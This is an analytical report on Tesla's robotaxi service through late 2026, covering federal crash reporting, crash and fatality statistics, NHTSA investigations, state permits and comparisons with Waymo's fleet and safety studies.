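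Tesla now has roughly one robotaxi for every 3,200 people in its service areas. At that ratio, it could cover half the US population with about 53,000 cars, or five months of Cybercab production at full capacity. If Musk's population forecast requires only that people live inside a service area, Tesla could meet it with about a twentieth of the million robotaxis he also forecast.

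## Crash reports and the claim that self-driving is solved

When Musk called self-driving "essentially a solved problem" in January 2026, he could have meant at least four things. The first is that the software completes most trips without help. The second is that it drives more safely than a human, even unsupervised. The third is that it works anywhere, including on unfamiliar roads and in unfamiliar weather. The fourth is that the engineering is finished and only deployment remains, which means building cars, getting permits and expanding to more cities. Completing most trips is by far the easiest of these, and a fleet of a million driverless cars would need much more.

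Musk and Ashok Elluswamy have a better case that self-driving is solved than their critics usually allow. Since January, Tesla has started service in seven cities with no employee in the car, using cameras and a learned system, and its unsupervised mileage has doubled about once a month. Enthusiasts have crossed the country on FSD (Supervised) without taking over. In July, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 unsupervised miles. Musk also expects regulators to clamp down if a robotaxi injures even one person, so removing the monitors would have been reckless unless Tesla trusted the software. If self-driving is solved, local rules and operations are holding the service back, which is roughly how Tesla's executives explained its slow expansion.

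The evidence clearly supports the claim that the software completes most trips. Tesla's unsupervised cars have had about one reported crash for every 16,000 five-mile trips, by the calculation below. Some of those trips may have needed remote help. Crash reports are better evidence of safety than completed trips.

### What Tesla has to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the federal crash-reporting rules. It took effect six days before the Austin service opened and applies to any crash on a public road in which the automated system was in use within 30 seconds before impact, regardless of fault.

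Tesla has five days to report a robotaxi crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag inflates, or if a vehicle needs a tow. It has until the 15th of the following month to report a lesser crash that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Tesla must still report a crash that did less damage if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved. It doesn't have to report a crash in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $800 of damage.

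The reporting rules are looser for Level 2 systems. Companies have to report a Level 2 crash only if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Tesla's Bay Area cars use a Level 2 system, so the company does not have to report their minor crashes.

NHTSA lets a company claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Tesla kept its narratives confidential until May 2026, when it refiled all 17 of its robotaxi reports with the text visible, as Electrek reported. Before then, outsiders could see, for example, that a robotaxi had hit a fixed object, but not how the crash happened.

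The file also lacks mileage, the most important figure for calculating a crash rate. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to submit their mileage or fleet size, and the agency does not adjust the crash counts for either. Anyone calculating a rate has to take the miles from Tesla's own announcements.

Tesla has also submitted driver-assistance crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes. NHTSA began an audit of the late reports in August 2025, and Tesla blamed a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA followed up with questions that October in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The audit concerned customers' cars, but it is a reason to treat the latest months of any Tesla crash count as provisional.

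### Nine crashes in 2025, and 43 by September 2026

When the unsupervised rides began in January 2026, the public file listed nine robotaxi crashes in Austin during 2025, all with a safety monitor on board. That count may be slightly low, because Tesla had until 15 January to report minor crashes from December. By the end of March, the total since July 2025 was 17, all with monitors on board.

Most of the 17 crashes were minor. EVWire, which published the full set of narratives, gives an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour. In several cases the Tesla had stopped and another vehicle, a scooter, a bus or a pedicab ran into it. Others happened while the Tesla was parking or in a construction zone.

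Remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025 a robotaxi would not move forward and its monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left, and drove the car up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that both cars had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

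The most recent full tally runs to September 2026 and comes from Motorhead, which compiled it from NHTSA's data.

| Robotaxi crashes, July 2025 to September 2026 | With a monitor | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 19 | 24 |
| No reported injury | 17 | 23 |
| Injury crashes | 2 | 1 |
| Injury crashes with hospital treatment | 1 | 1 |

The first unsupervised crashes happened in May. There were three each in May, June and July, nine in August and six in September. At least six had happened by 22 July, when Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents". None of those six involved a reported injury, so the claim is defensible if "notable" means serious, but it could easily give readers the impression that there had been no crashes.

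The one unsupervised injury crash is almost certainly a September case in Dallas listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The Model Y drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour with two riders inside, and one later told Tesla they had sought medical care. Motorhead says the injury "required hospitalization", a stronger claim than the narrative supports.

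*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight Cybercab crashes in the model's first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened on driverless robotaxi duty at about 5 miles per hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened during faster test drives with a driver on board. Some of the eight are probably already in Motorhead's tally, so adding them to the 43 would count some crashes twice.

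### One crash every 83,000 miles

Tesla's unsupervised cars had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September, when Motorhead's count also stops. Dividing two million miles by 24 crashes gives one crash every 83,000 miles, or 12 per million. With so few crashes, chance alone makes the 95% range wide, from about one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000. If Tesla's total leaves out empty trips between customers, the true rate is somewhat lower, because crashes on those trips still go into the file.

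A similar figure for the monitored cars would be misleading because the 2.1 million monitored miles up to July include miles driven in the Bay Area, where Tesla doesn't have to report minor crashes.

Tesla's mileage doesn't support Motorhead's conclusion that the robotaxis have become less safe, which it bases on crashes rising faster than miles. If the total grew at a steady percentage rate between the announcements of 22 July and 3 September, the unsupervised cars drove roughly 470,000 miles in August and crashed once per 52,000 miles. In September they drove about a million miles and had six crashes, or one per 170,000 miles. The crash rate does look worse in August than in July, but September's looks about a third of August's. At August's rate there would have been 19 crashes in September, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, though late crash reports could explain part of it.

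### Comparing the robotaxis with human drivers

According to federal figures, US police record about six million crashes a year and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles, which works out to one crash every 530,000 miles. Because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, the average vehicle is in a police-recorded crash about once every 300,000 miles. At one crash every 83,000 miles, a robotaxi appears to crash three to four times as often as a human driver.

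But the two counts cover different events. People who scrape a fence at 8 miles per hour seldom call the police, while Tesla has to report such crashes. The two rates would be equal if police would never have heard of about 70% of the robotaxi crashes, which is quite possible with average speeds of around 6 miles per hour.

Crash comparisons should also account for fault. A stationary robotaxi hit by a bus is not at fault, unless it stopped somewhere unsafe. Human drivers also get hit through no fault of their own, so a fair comparison includes such crashes for both or excludes them for both. Excluding them only from Tesla's total would make the robotaxis look safer than they are relative to human drivers.

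It can be hard to tell from a crash report whether the software in a customer's car was to blame. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found new reports covering three deaths in which Tesla listed one of its systems as in use, but redactions limited what the public could learn about the causes. In another fatal crash, in Texas in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The Associated Press (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, took this as a sign that the software was not responsible.

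The routes also differ. Tesla chooses where its robotaxis go, and in several cities it began with quieter neighbourhoods away from the centre. The US average includes icy roads, drunk drivers and cars with worn brakes, but also many motorway miles, where minor bumps are rarer than in city traffic. It isn't clear which difference is larger. A good comparison would match the roads and the severity of the crashes, as Waymo's safety studies try to do.

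A crash that a monitor prevented doesn't appear in the file, so the 19 monitored crashes reflect how the software and an employee performed together. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often a monitor stepped in, as one did at the railway crossing in July 2025.

The same problem affects Tesla's best-known safety statistic, that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Every FSD mile in that comparison had a human ready to take over. Even if the figure is right, it is evidence that an attentive person with FSD is safer than a person without it, while Musk's claim is true only if the car is safer with no one watching. The newsletter Motorhead also disputes the trend, counting 950 airbag-deployment crashes among Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up by about 170% in a year. But Tesla's customers were also driving more miles with FSD,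 and a larger share of them in cities, so the rise in crashes alone doesn't show that the software got worse.

### Ten million miles without a death

Nobody has reported a death in a crash involving a Tesla robotaxi. Deaths are so rare, however, that even if none occurred in the ten million miles Tesla had announced by 2 December, that would be only weak evidence that the robotaxis are safe.

Suppose that deaths happen at random, at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

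e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After ten million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 30 per 100 million miles. The US rate is about 1.2, so this record can't rule out software that is 25 times as deadly as the average human driver, or software that is far safer. An ordinary human driver would have an 89% chance of covering the same distance without a death, and a driver ten times as dangerous would still have a 30% chance.

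The same formula gives the mileage needed to establish parity. The upper bound falls to 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles when *n* reaches 3 divided by that rate, or 250 million miles without a death.

A system as safe as the average human would have a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would average three deaths in 250 million miles. To have an even chance, a system would need a death rate less than a quarter of the human one. If one death occurred, Tesla would need nearly 400 million miles to reach the same conclusion.

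At the early December pace of 230,000 miles a day, the fleet would take almost three years to get from ten million miles to 250 million. If mileage kept doubling every 27 days, the fleet would get there in early April 2027. So Tesla could have reasonable evidence on deaths fairly soon if the growth lasts. But Tesla keeps changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. The national average is also a lenient standard for slow city driving, because a disproportionate share of US road deaths happens on fast rural roads.

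Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury data will be informative sooner. The average US vehicle is in a police-recorded injury crash roughly once every million miles. Tesla's unsupervised cars had one such crash in nearly two million miles. That looks slightly better, but it is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4 per million miles. As of September, the evidence could not establish whether an unsupervised Tesla was safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

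### Glare, red lights and school zones

NHTSA's investigations are among the best evidence on whether the software works anywhere. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla about the Austin robotaxis within days of the June 2025 opening, after videos appeared to show them breaking traffic laws. Since then, the agency has examined both the robotaxis and the FSD software in customers' cars.

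| Subject | Cars covered | Opened | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million | October 2024 | Engineering analysis; NHTSA asked for more data in July 2026 |
| Late crash reports | – | August 2025 | NHTSA sent questions in October 2025 |
| FSD and traffic laws | 2.9 million | October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation; Tesla's answers due in February 2026 |
| Cybercab certification | About 1,000 | September 2026 | Audit open |
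| Robotaxis in school zones | About 1,000 | October 2026 | NHTSA deciding whether to investigate |

There were no reports by early December that any of these had led to a recall.

The visibility inquiry has gone furthest. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The inquiry covers nine crashes, one fatal, in glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also thinks such crashes may have been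 under-reported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

Tesla said in April 2025 that it had solved the problem of glare with "direct photon counting", a different way of processing what the cameras record. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking which cars had it and whether it worked, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive because Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, but the document's contents are not public.

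These findings come from customers' cars and may not apply to the robotaxis, which run a modified version of the software. If they do, the consequences would be worse in a robotaxi, because FSD (Supervised) can respond to fog by alerting the driver, while a Cybercab has to detect the loss of visibility on its own and then stop somewhere safe.

The traffic-law inquiry began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Several of the red-light cases happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. A general self-driving solution should not need fixes for individual intersections. In January 2026 Tesla asked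 for five more weeks to answer one of the agency's questions because it had 8,313 records left to check by hand and could check about 300 a day, according to its request in a file published by NHTSA.

The school-zone case is at a much earlier stage. NHTSA has only opened a petition from a member of the public and must decide whether to grant it, although Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls it a probe. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner supplied three videos. Still, speeding in school zones is a plausible error for this software, because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing.

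### Whether only deployment remains

Some of the remaining work really is deployment. On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that a car without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to such a car, which better driving software would not resolve.

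The crashes involving remote operators are harder to explain as a deployment problem. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash with a remote operator driving, this time in Houston, and noted that in all three the software got stuck and a human took over remotely, then crashed the car. By September, Motorhead had counted five such crashes, three of them since the unsupervised rides began. In two of the five, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the report's driver field, so the public learned of the operator only from the narrative. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

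Motorhead also objects that Tesla reported its system as "engaged" in all five cases. That may be correct under NHTSA's rules, which count a system as engaged if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The more important objection is that the cars needed someone to drive them. In four of the five cases, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself.

Five crashes are too few to make remote driving look especially dangerous, and there is no public figure for how often it happens. But needing remote drivers could limit the fleet's size. If every robotaxi needed five minutes of remote driving a day, Tesla could support 1,300 cars with about 14 people working eight-hour shifts. For a million cars, it would need more than 10,000 people.

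## Waymo's record as a comparison

Waymo's record helps show whether Musk missed his dates because no company could run driverless taxis in time or because Tesla in particular couldn't. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and worked on the same problem throughout the years of Musk's forecasts.

### Driverless taxis in 2020

Waymo opened its service near Phoenix, Arizona, in stages that are sometimes confused in reports. It started a trial with invited "early riders" in 2017, and on 5 December 2018 it announced a commercial ride service called Waymo One (Waymo, 2018). Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Rolls Out First Phase of Commercial Autonomous Ride-Hailing* (2018) reported that only a few hundred people could use it at first and that every ride had a safety driver.

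Waymo gave its first driverless rides to a few hundred early riders in the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). The riders had signed nondisclosure agreements, so outsiders knew little about the rides. Driverless trips made up 5 to 10% of Waymo's rides in 2020 until 8 October, when the company opened them to existing Waymo One customers and, over the next several weeks, to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2020). No human was driving these cars "either in the vehicle or remotely", according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020).

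In January 2026 Bloomberg News wrote that Waymo had started offering driverless rides in late 2018, but the paid service Waymo launched then had safety drivers. By the same standard, Tesla's service would have been driverless in June 2025, when every car had a safety monitor. Waymo gave its first public rides with no employee in the car five years and three months before Tesla did.

Driverless taxis existed before the end of 2020, Musk's deadline for a million of them. A forecast of a few robotaxis in one permissive state would have been achievable, though Tesla didn't achieve it. But CarScoops reported at the time that Waymo's driverless service covered only about 50 square miles. That is roughly the size of San Francisco.

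Waymo also grew slowly for years. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, more than two and a half years after the public opening. At Waymo's current rate of about 16 rides per car per day, roughly 90 cars could provide that many. Musk expected software that worked in one place to turn a huge fleet into robotaxis almost at once. Waymo had such software in 2020 and still needed years to build a fleet of a few thousand, although it lacked Tesla's advantage of having cars already on the road.

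### Half the population, and the schedule for 2026

Musk forecast that Tesla's robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. Waymo, the market leader, was much larger than Tesla's service by then. Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides for the year and more than 400,000 a week by early February, in six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. About 40 million people live in those areas, which is 12% of the country and less than a quarter of the number in Musk's forecast. That figure overstates Waymo's reach because it includes many suburbs that Waymo didn't serve.

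Tesla's schedule for the first half of 2026 was far more realistic. By 30 June, Waymo was carrying the public without a driver in five of the seven metropolitan areas that Tesla had planned to open by then: Phoenix, Miami, Dallas, Houston and Orlando. Tesla had opened two of the seven. In Tampa, Tesla started in July, before Waymo started there on 1 September.

| | Waymo, January 2026 | Tesla, January 2026 | Waymo, late 2026 | Tesla, late 2026 |
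|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas with driverless rides | 6 | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Cars | Over 3,000 | Probably up to 8 unsupervised | 4,488 | Over 1,300, probably including some with drivers |
| Rides per week | Over 400,000 | Not published | Over 500,000 | Not published |
| Total driverless miles | 170.7 million | Very few | 271.3 million by June | 10 million "autonomous" |
| Driverless miles per week | About 4 million | Very few | About 6 million | About 1.6 million |

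Some of the figures used for Waymo in January date from slightly later. The fleet size comes from a summary of TechCrunch's *Waymo's skyrocketing ridership in one chart*, published in March, and the weekly mileage comes from a Waymo safety update from around the same time. The 170.7 million miles in Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, are the total through December 2025.

The most reliable number for late 2026 is the fleet of 4,488, because in November Waymo recalled every car it had (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The number of cities is less certain. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas. Fifteen fits better with Waymo's announcements that it was in 14 cities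 in September and carrying riders in Las Vegas by October. The figures for weekly rides and miles come from FutureSearch, a forecasting site that collects company statements.

The total of 271.3 million miles is too low because it is exactly the sum of the mileage Waymo lists for five metropolitan areas and leaves out the rest. At 4 to 6 million miles a week since June, even this incomplete total would have reached 360 to 400 million by early December.

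Waymo is missing targets too. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November 2026 it reported just over half a million. According to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, it also wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. With a month to go, Waymo had reached little more than half of each target. Its forecasts were therefore too high by a factor of about two, whereas Musk's 2025 population forecast was too high by a factor of hundreds.

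### What makes the two companies hard to compare

Waymo started earlier and has spent heavily on this one business. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in September. Tesla funds its robotaxis alongside its car business, and part of its self-driving spending goes into software that its customers buy. Waymo operates its own fleet and in some cities finds riders through Uber's app, while Tesla eventually wants its customers' cars to provide much of the service. Comparing fleet sizes can't show which business will make more money.

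Their mileage figures aren't perfectly comparable either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data to show that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles between July and September had no rider on board. Comparing Waymo's total miles with Tesla's paid miles, as news reports have done, therefore makes Tesla look further behind than it is.

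Tesla doesn't publish how many rides it gives, but Waymo's California figures can be used to make a rough guess. If Tesla's cars also carried a passenger for about 52% of their miles, and the average ride was 4.25 miles, 230,000 miles a day would be about 28,000 rides, or 200,000 a week. That would be around two-fifths of Waymo's total.

Waymo's record is a minimum for what was achievable, since a bolder or richer company might have gone faster. But it would have had to go much faster to make Musk's number realistic, because even in late 2026 Waymo and Tesla together had fewer than 6,000 robotaxis.

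### Waymo's safety studies

Waymo has much better evidence than Tesla that its cars are safer than human drivers. Its researchers count the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and divide them by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. For the human benchmark, they use police-recorded crashes and estimated mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. They weight the benchmark toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary a lot between districts.

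*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied an early version of this method to 7.14 million miles driven up to October 2023. The rate of crashes with a reported injury was 0.41 per million miles, 85% below the 2.80 for human drivers. Six of the paper's seven authors then wrote a study of 56.7 million miles, in which suspected serious injuries were also 85% lower. All seven work for Waymo. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* peer-reviewed both papers. Waymo also publishes its mileage and the identification numbers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

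Waymo now updates the results on its website. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo gives for the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |

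The researchers raise the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. This adjustment favours Waymo, but even without it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be 74% lower than the human rate, which would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6.

The choice of human drivers matters more, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without modern safety features. That is the right comparison for predicting what happens if Waymos replace average traffic, but it doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than an alert, sober person in a new car. There is also too little evidence to compare deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo's three or so serious crashes could include anywhere from none to three fatal ones.

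The studies also leave out freeway driving, which caused problems for Waymo in 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city. That month it also recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. After hundreds of millions of driverless miles, Waymo was still finding basic situations that its software couldn't handle, which is a reason to doubt that self-driving was "essentially a solved problem" in January.

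It is hard to say whether Waymo's cars are safer than Tesla's. In California, Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles from July to September, counting any contact. Tesla's unsupervised cars had about 12 reported crashes per million miles up to September, under a narrower definition. But if Tesla's mileage leaves out empty trips, and those are as common as Waymo's, most of the gap disappears. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers in Austin would have had about six injury crashes in the nearly two million miles over which Tesla had one. However, the benchmark is for the busy streets where Waymo operates, and Tesla has often kept to quieter ones.

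### Lidar and maps, or cameras alone

Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so it measures the distance to an object directly, even in the dark. Radar does the same with radio waves and also works in fog. If one sensor fails or misreads something, data from the others may reveal the mistake. Waymo also makes a detailed map of each area in advance, and the car compares what it senses with the lanes, kerbs and signals on the map.

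Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, and the software has to work out distances from the images. This saves the cost of other sensors. Musk has argued that the approach is also more general, because people drive with their eyes, so a system that can interpret camera images should be able to drive on unfamiliar roads. But glare or fog can obscure every camera's view at once. Maps, in turn, become wrong when roadworks change the road, which may be part of the reason Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones.

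Waymo tests each city separately. It first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but with only employees as passengers, then with members of the public from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to everyone. The waiting-list stage lasted from February to August 2026 in Dallas. In San Diego and Tampa it lasted six weeks, from 1 September to 14 October, according to Waymo's posts. So testing city by city isn't necessarily slow, and Waymo has become faster at it.

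Musk had presented Tesla's general software as the alternative to this method, and in July 2025 he expected the network to grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". But on the July 2026 earnings call, his executives defended Tesla's own city-by-city expansion. CTV News reported that Barclays analysts noted the lack of new expansion targets, and Tesla's shares were down 13% the following afternoon.

Tesla's city-by-city expansion is consistent with the claim that its software is general. Since January, the company has opened in six more metropolitan areas without putting monitors in the cars, so its software has transferred to new roads, but so has Waymo's.

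### Whether Tesla can overtake

Tesla's case for overtaking Waymo depends on manufacturing. Waymo buys cars from other companies and fits them with computers and sensors, while Tesla builds its own, without lidar. At full capacity, Tesla could in principle produce 20,000 Cybercabs in about two months, as many cars as Waymo reportedly wants in its fleet by the end of 2027. It also has millions of cars on the road that a software update might one day turn into robotaxis, although none had joined the service by early December.

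A cheap car is less of an advantage if it needs a lot of help. Hubbard found that Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars in California 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once a day per car. Tesla and six other companies declined to give Senator Markey this kind of figure, so it is unclear whether Tesla's cars need more or less help than Waymo's.

Recent growth supports Tesla's case, and in Austin Tesla may already have caught up with Waymo. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo had more than 300 cars there in September. At Waymo's average of about 190 miles per car per day, 300 cars would drive about 400,000 miles a week. Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin in the week to 18 October.

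Tesla's service is much thinner elsewhere. In Houston, the same estimate gave Waymo more than 50 cars in about 50 square miles. Tesla had 34 cars there in late October. Its zone was about as large as the nearly 250 square miles that Waymo was adding across five cities that week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

If Tesla's weekly miles kept doubling every 27 days and Waymo's kept growing as they have since the spring, Tesla would pass Waymo around the end of January 2027. Tesla would need more than 5,000 cars by then, about four times its current fleet, and its factory could probably supply them.

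Even if Tesla passed Waymo in miles, it might not be carrying more people. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, because most of the extra miles were driven without passengers. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers wanted them. Tesla could do the same, and outsiders might not notice because it publishes miles but not rides.

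## Permits, filings and court rulings on why the forecasts missed

Musk made both of his large forecasts conditional on regulatory approval. The million robotaxis he forecast in 2019 needed it in at least some places, and his July 2025 forecast of reaching half the US population was "subject to regulatory approvals". There is very little record of regulators refusing or delaying Tesla's applications while its cars were ready, as there should be if regulators were the reason he missed. In some states Tesla already had the permission it needed, and in others it hadn't asked for it.

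### What the states required

The United States has no national robotaxi permit. Federal rules cover how a car is built, and each state decides who may run one without a driver and charge for the ride.

Texas has allowed cars with no human on board since 2017, under a law that also stops cities from adding their own rules. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 and got a state ride-hailing licence in August, according to Just Auto. Tesla chose to keep the safety monitors until January, though it ran empty cars around the city in December. Texas has since begun to require authorisation from its motor vehicle department, which had authorised 42 Tesla robotaxis by about June 2026. Volunteers could find only 14 unsupervised Teslas in all markets at the time, so the state's limit didn't keep the fleet small.

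Florida likewise lets fully autonomous cars carry passengers with no human on board, under a 2019 law, and companies need insurance but no special state permit. Tesla still missed its June deadline in all three of its Florida cities and started service there in July.

Arizona's transportation department granted Tesla a ride-hailing permit on 17 November 2025, four days after the company applied, EVMagz reported. News sites disagreed about what it allowed. EVMagz called it the last regulatory step before Tesla could charge for autonomous rides, while Just Auto, citing Reuters, wrote that it didn't cover driverless operation. InsideEVs first reported in *Tesla Gets Approval To Launch Robotaxi Service In Arizona* that Tesla could operate without safety monitors, then corrected the article. The permit probably didn't allow driverless rides, since Tesla's testing permission required a safety driver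 and the company had applied separately to test without one.

Even on the narrower reading, Tesla could have opened in Phoenix with monitors at any time after that November, and doing so would have met its January 2026 schedule, which didn't specify the kind of supervision. A year later Tesla was not known to have opened there. Arizona may have been slow to approve driverless rides for Tesla in particular, but the state allows them in general, since Waymo has offered them near Phoenix for years.

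Tesla's problem in Nevada was a late permit application. Testing there requires a registry form, proof of $5 million of insurance and a promise to report incidents within ten days, according to EVMagz. Teslarati reported that Tesla submitted its testing application on 3 September 2025. Carrying paying passengers requires a separate permit. The docket number in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) suggests that Tesla applied for that permit in May 2026, while Fortune (2026) gives June. Tesla had told investors in January that it would open in Las Vegas by 30 June, so it was asking to run up to 5,000 cars within weeks of that deadline.

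The Nevada Transportation Authority first allowed ten cars, in a corridor along the Strip and at no more than 45 miles per hour. On 20 August it approved up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis for the first 12 months, subject to conditions, and up to 1,000 for Waymo. The process took about three months, so if Tesla had applied in January, when it published the schedule, it might have had an answer in April. By early December, more than three months after the approval, there were no reports that Tesla had opened in Las Vegas.

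Musk's best case for blaming regulation is in California. A company there needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test and then deploy driverless cars, and further permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. But Bloomberg News reported in January 2026 that Tesla had not yet applied for the driverless testing permit. The rules may have discouraged Tesla from applying, but they can't explain the failure of a forecast that Musk made knowing what they were.

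| State | Needed for paid driverless rides | Tesla's position at the end of 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No special permit at first; state authorisation later | Ride-hailing licence | 42 cars authorised by about June |
| Florida | Insurance | No service | Three cities open in July |
| Arizona | Ride-hailing permit and clearance to run without a driver | Permit to charge for rides with a monitor | Not known to be open |
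| Nevada | Testing registration and a network permit | Application for testing only | Up to 5,000 cars approved in August |
| California | Permits from two agencies | Charter permit for cars with a human driver | No driverless testing application as of January |

The July 2025 forecast would have failed even if regulators in all five states had approved everything on the day Musk spoke. Those states have about 105 million people, or 31% of the country, according to census figures. Even if Tesla had served every resident there, it would have needed to reach another 65 million people in other states in a little over five months.

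### The Cybercab's missing pedals

Federal rules didn't cause either forecast to miss, because Tesla's robotaxis were Model Ys until September 2026. Outlook Business' *US regulator NHTSA has opened an investigation* notes that those cars have the steering wheel, pedals and other equipment that the rules require. Tesla is counting on the Cybercab, which lacks that equipment, for most of its growth.

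American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. NHTSA opened its audit of the Cybercab on the day the car entered service. In its announcement, it supported driverless cars in general and mentioned eight sets of rules it was rewriting for them, but added that "existing standards remain in force" until it finished.

A week later, NHTSA followed the audit with a special order, a legal demand. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) describes 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to do so fully and truthfully. In one, NHTSA asked how the car meets the braking standard, which requires a driver to work the brakes with a foot control. Others cover mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to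 certify the car. NHTSA also asked about Tesla's likely defence, that rules for human drivers don't apply to a car that never has one.

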